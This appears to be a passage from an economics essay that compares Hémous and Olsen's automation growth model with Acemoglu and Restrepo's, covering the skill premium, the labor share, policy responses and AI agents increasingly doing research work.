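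The evidence on standardization is more encouraging for low-skill workers. Autor and colleagues found that people in jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned almost 5 percent more than similar people in jobs that already existed in 1970. The advantage was under 2 percent for jobs from the previous two decades and had vanished for jobs from the 1970s. It may fade because more people learn the necessary skills or because demand for those skills declines, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

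Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, measured more directly who works with a technology as it ages. They traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), 57 percent of the jobs associated with a new technology require a college degree, but only 34 percent do after eighty years. In their model, low-skill workers lose ground when new technologies arrive faster than old ones become standardized. A burst of new technologies after 1970 raises the model's college premium by 32 percent, and this rise begins to reverse in the 2010s.

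These figures show that standardization happens and takes decades, but they don't establish that ξ is 1. The job postings cover only 2011 to 2023, too short a period to follow one technology for eighty years. Older technologies may have needed fewer graduates from the start, and today's may never become as accessible.

Future technology could also change how quickly low-skill workers catch up. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimated a task model in which AI can automate tasks, simplify them, or make workers more productive. Wage inequality narrows in their scenarios, which range from slow to rapid AI progress, mainly because simplification lets lower-skill workers do jobs they could not do before. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this would be faster or more complete standardization. The finding is a projection and depends on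 how much AI simplifies the work that people still do.

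## Which assumption makes the models disagree, and what follows from it?

Hémous and Olsen trace the disagreement to how much better machines become when a new product arrives. In their survey, they write down a small model that contains both possibilities. The output of one product is

y = [b × l + α × b^ς × x]^β × [b × h]^(1−β)

The letters l, h, x, α and β mean the same as in their own model. The new term, b, is a productivity level that rises exponentially from each product to the next. The parameter ς (not σ) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much machine productivity rises with b. Suppose people are twice as productive in a new product as in an old one. If ς is 0, machines are equally productive in both. If ς is 0.5, they are 41 percent more productive in the new one, and if ς is 1, they are twice as productive.

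The combined model leaves out innovators' decisions. Inventors add the same number of products every year, and firms automate each product at a constant rate. Old products stay on the market, unlike old tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but buyers spend a shrinking share of their income on them because newer products are better.

### Machines in new products

A machine costs one unit of the final good, so low-skill workers are cheaper than machines in the newest product when the wage is below b^(1−ς). If ς is 0, this threshold rises as fast as workers' productivity, so wages can grow at that rate forever without making workers more expensive relative to machines in new products.

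If ς is above 0, wages outgrow the threshold. As in Hémous and Olsen's own model, the two wages then diverge because buyers switch to automated products, which need high-skill workers but not low-skill ones.

Hémous and Olsen prove that the two wages grow at the same rate in the long run only if ς is exactly 0. The table applies their growth formulas to the earlier illustration, with σ at 3 and β at 0.5, and assumes that b rises by 1 percent a year in the newest product.

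| ς | Growth of low-skill wages | Growth of high-skill wages | Skill premium after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | unchanged |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.1% | 7% higher |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | about 40% higher |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | doubled |

With these values, high-skill workers receive all the extra growth from better machines. When ς is 1, their wages grow 1 + β(σ−1) times as fast as low-skill wages, the same factor as in Hémous and Olsen's original model. A small positive ς would be hard to detect, because when ς is 0.1 the premium takes seventy years to rise by 7 percent.

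The result resembles a theorem Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961, which says that steady growth with constant income shares requires technical progress to be labor-augmenting. Joseph Zeira and Hideki Nakamura needed a related assumption in a 2018 model, where growth is balanced only if machines are less productive in newer tasks.

This diagnosis is Hémous and Olsen's. Acemoglu and Restrepo gave their own in 2017, when they discussed a draft of "Rise of the Machines". They wrote that in its model, high wages encourage automation and no other kind of innovation counters the resulting imbalance in the long run. That is only partly right. New products do stop the automated share from rising, but they don't stop wages from diverging, because they give low-skill workers no lasting advantage over machines. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and Hémous and Olsen's is more precise.

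Acemoglu and Restrepo do make the assumption that Hémous and Olsen single out, that machines are equally productive in every task they can do, while people are more productive in newer tasks. They defend it with their answer to Leontief, that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. The history of the railroad and software supports them, but some new products, such as microchips, have depended on precise machinery from the start.

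### A narrower dispute about skills

The two models are closer on inequality than on balanced growth. In Hémous and Olsen's model, the skill premium keeps rising even after the labor share becomes constant. Acemoglu and Restrepo's extension also leaves low-skill workers ever further behind if ξ is below 1, which means they never fully catch up in older tasks. Both models thus allow a future in which workers as a group keep a constant share of income while low-skill workers' part of that share shrinks toward zero.

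The combined model also assumes, optimistically, that a new product raises the productivity of low-skill and high-skill workers equally and immediately. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's extension, low-skill workers catch up only after a delay, and only if ξ is 1. Together, the models suggest that a stable premium requires machines to gain nothing from new products and low-skill workers to catch up completely. Nothing in either model pushes the economy toward those conditions.

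### Could the labor share fall to zero?

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, reach a bleaker conclusion about labor as a whole, at first without assuming any technical progress. Their argument starts from the fact that the owner of one machine can buy a hundred more, while a worker who learns new skills still has only one body.

They assume that machines could do every task at some cost, including making robots. As households save, machines become plentiful relative to people. Wages rise, but robots stay cheap because robots can make robots. Automation then becomes profitable in one industry after another.

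Displaced workers can move to industries that still need them. But if the way people divide their spending among goods changes little as they grow richer, these industries do not expand enough to keep labor's share of income from tending to zero. Wages may still rise without limit, but more slowly than income from capital.

Ray and Mookherjee also explain how labor could keep a positive share, for example if consumers keep moving to goods that are hard to automate. Suppose consumers divide their spending equally among n goods and machines have taken over the first √n. With 100 goods, machines make 10 percent of them, and with 10,000 goods only 1 percent. Ray and Mookherjee cite evidence that people with higher incomes spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods.

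Work that by its nature needs a human, such as live music, does not guarantee labor a share of income. Its price rises without limit relative to other goods, and if consumers respond by spending a smaller share of their income on it, labor's share disappears. Labor does better if consumers find such work hard to do without. Hémous and Olsen describe a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which one task cannot easily replace another. As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts toward the tasks that people still do, and growth can be nearly balanced even without new tasks.

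Ray and Mookherjee object that Acemoglu and Restrepo build an advantage for people into their model, and ask why new tasks could not favor robots or why people could not regain their edge in old tasks. In Ray and Mookherjee's extension, inventors can improve machines, robots or human workers on equal terms, and they earn fees proportional to total spending on whatever they improve. Spending on machines grows without limit as they accumulate, so inventors improve machines as fast as they can. Human productivity therefore cannot grow faster than machine productivity, and labor's share again tends to zero.

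That extension depends on a market-size effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model does not have. Their innovators earn the difference in cost between using a person and using a machine for a particular task, so a larger stock of machines does not by itself make automation more attractive. Ray and Mookherjee also assume that households save enough for machines to accumulate without limit. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, an economy with such cheap capital can also become fully automated. The objection therefore shows how much the balanced growth result depends on people's advantage in new work, but does not refute that result.

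### Two readings of the American record

Hémous and Olsen interpret the fall in the American labor share and the rise in the skill premium since the 1980s as signs of a maturing economy, and see no need for an outside cause.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, market forces normally restore the balance, so a lasting decline needs an outside cause. In a 2019 paper, they found that US productivity grew more slowly after 1987 than before. They blamed tax advantages for equipment, a popular focus on automation, and weaker government support for innovation, which tends to favor new tasks.

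International comparisons give mixed evidence. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) notes that inequality has risen and the labor share has fallen in much of the industrialized world. A common stage of development would explain this more easily than American tax law, but the tax law could also affect other countries because companies that develop machines for American factories sell them abroad.

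But maturity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because countries with similar wages have had different experiences. Hémous told *The Progressive Post* in the winter of 2018–19 that inequality had increased in the United States and Britain, but that in France and Germany it had changed little among the best-paid quarter of the population, excluding the top 1 percent. He thought other developments had probably offset the effect of technology there.

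Ray and Mookherjee also cite research that attributes a substantial part of the worldwide fall in the labor share to cheaper capital goods. Cheaper machines could have encouraged automation even if low-skill wages and government policy had not changed.

Evidence that high wages lead to more automation cannot settle the disagreement between the models. The patent study by Hémous, Olsen and colleagues supports this link, and their survey lists other examples. After the United States ended the Bracero program for Mexican seasonal farm workers in 1964, patenting increased for the crops that had relied on them most. German regions that received more ethnic German immigrants from the collapsing Soviet Union produced fewer automation patents.

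Both models predict that automation responds to labor costs. In Hémous and Olsen's model, rising wages start the wave of automation, while in Acemoglu and Restrepo's, the same sensitivity to labor costs later ends it. The models differ on how productive machines are in new work, which counts of automation patents do not measure.

The slowdown in productivity is not evidence for one model over the other either. Acemoglu and Restrepo can attribute it to scientists switching from creating new tasks to developing automation, but Hémous and Olsen's extended model also fits American productivity growth.

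### Is there too much automation?

If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right about the cause, the government could raise the labor share by taxing equipment and labor more equally and funding more research into new tasks. If Hémous and Olsen are right, these measures might slow the rise in inequality but would not stop it. To keep up, low-skill workers would need ever larger transfers, or more of them would have to become high-skill.

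Hémous's remarks to Bloëdt fit this second view. He wanted to protect workers more than jobs, through redistributive taxes and training that helps people move between sectors. He also mentioned a universal income and a gift of shares to some people when they turn 18. He said that automation had been going on for thirty or forty years and that he did not believe predictions of mass unemployment within twenty years.

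Rising inequality doesn't necessarily mean there is too much automation, because a market that produces it might still produce the right amount of innovation. In both models, innovators capture only part of the benefit they create, whether they automate or invent something new, so in principle there could be too little automation as well as too much.

Labor market problems can make automation profitable for a firm but wasteful for society. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, would work for $12, and cannot find another job. A machine that does the same work for $18 saves the firm $2 an hour. But society loses $6, because it uses $18 of resources to free an hour that was worth only $12 to the worker.

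Acemoglu and Restrepo have suggested that the benefits of automation arrive sooner than those of new tasks, which biases innovators toward automation. Hémous and Olsen show how the same bias could arise in their model. As the model stands, only the firm that makes a product can automate it, and the profits it expects from doing so later are part of the reason to invent the product. If outsiders could automate the product and take those profits, fewer people would invent new products.

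Acemoglu and colleagues add that firms may use automation to reduce pay in jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere. They cite evidence that firms target these jobs. A firm can gain from a machine that lowers total output if the machine shifts enough of the workers' pay to shareholders.

These arguments are valid whichever growth model is right. A government can correct a tax code that favors machines without knowing whether the economy is on a balanced growth path. It is unclear how large the excess is. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates of how far AI developers favor automation, and they rely on anecdotal evidence that much current AI work focuses on it.

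Their February 2026 paper proposes nine ways to encourage AI that makes human skills more valuable. These include equal tax treatment of labor and equipment, research grants for AI that works with people, stronger antitrust enforcement, and legal protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI. They see the best opportunities in health care and education. Government insurance funds 43 percent of American health spending, and public money 92 percent of school spending, so the government can influence what AI developers build for both.

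One of their examples is an AI tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults and recommend repairs. It reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. In the combined model, a tool that makes people more productive in new work, without making machines better at doing that work alone, would mean a lower ς. If policy can encourage such tools, it can change the assumption the two models disagree on. Looser licensing rules, another of the nine proposals, would let nurses and paralegals use AI to take on work now reserved for doctors and lawyers. That would resemble faster standardization in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

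### When machines can do high-skill work

Hémous and Olsen assume that only people do high-skill production and research, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that only people do the newest tasks and research. AI puts both assumptions in doubt. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its AI agent Codex in the company's legal department rose 13-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. This shows that professionals are using AI more, but not that AI has replaced them.

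In 2025 Hémous and his coauthors called for research on how rising high-skill wages affect the development of technologies such as AI, according to the University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*. In their patent data, higher pay for skilled workers discouraged automation because the machines needed skilled operators. If AI can replace those workers, higher pay for them should encourage automation instead. Their wages would also lose the protection from automation that makes them grow faster than low-skill wages in Hémous and Olsen's model. The skill premium and the labor share could then both fall.

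Hémous and Olsen expect automating research to make growth explosive in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model as well as in their own. In the models as they stand, a fixed number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. If machines could also do research, a richer economy could use more of them, and the growth rate would keep rising.

The acceleration could be slow at first. Suppose the machines' weight in research is 10 percent, in the same sense that β is the weight of low-skill tasks in production. Doubling the number of machines then raises a growth rate of 2 percent to 2.14 percent. But faster growth brings the next doubling sooner, and the process has no limit.

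This conclusion depends on how research works. If some human tasks are essential and machines cannot make up for a shortage of people in them, those tasks limit the speed of research until machines can do them too. Ideas may also become harder to find.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, including science, and still finds no explosion. In his model, technology improves at a pace set by the growth of computing power, which he takes as given. Restrepo discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic.

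Restrepo's conclusion about labor is very different from the one he reached with Acemoglu. Once computers can do everything, no worker can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. In the version without AI in science, output grows with computing power while wages level off, so labor's share of income tends to zero, although average wages end up higher than before. The labor share was stable in the earlier model because people still had tasks that machines could not do, and here they no longer do.

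Acemoglu and colleagues consider such a future distant. They argue that an AI must be almost flawless to replace an expert but can be a useful assistant even if it makes mistakes. Developments at OpenAI later in 2026 partly support their view. In September the company announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" (quoted in Gear Live, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that people at the company still set research priorities and hand over very little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

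Other figures suggest that the human role in research is shrinking quickly. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents did less work than its human researchers, measured by time. By September they were doing 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Time spent is an imperfect measure of research progress, and tasks that are hard to automate could still slow it. But machines already do some of the research that only people do in both growth models.
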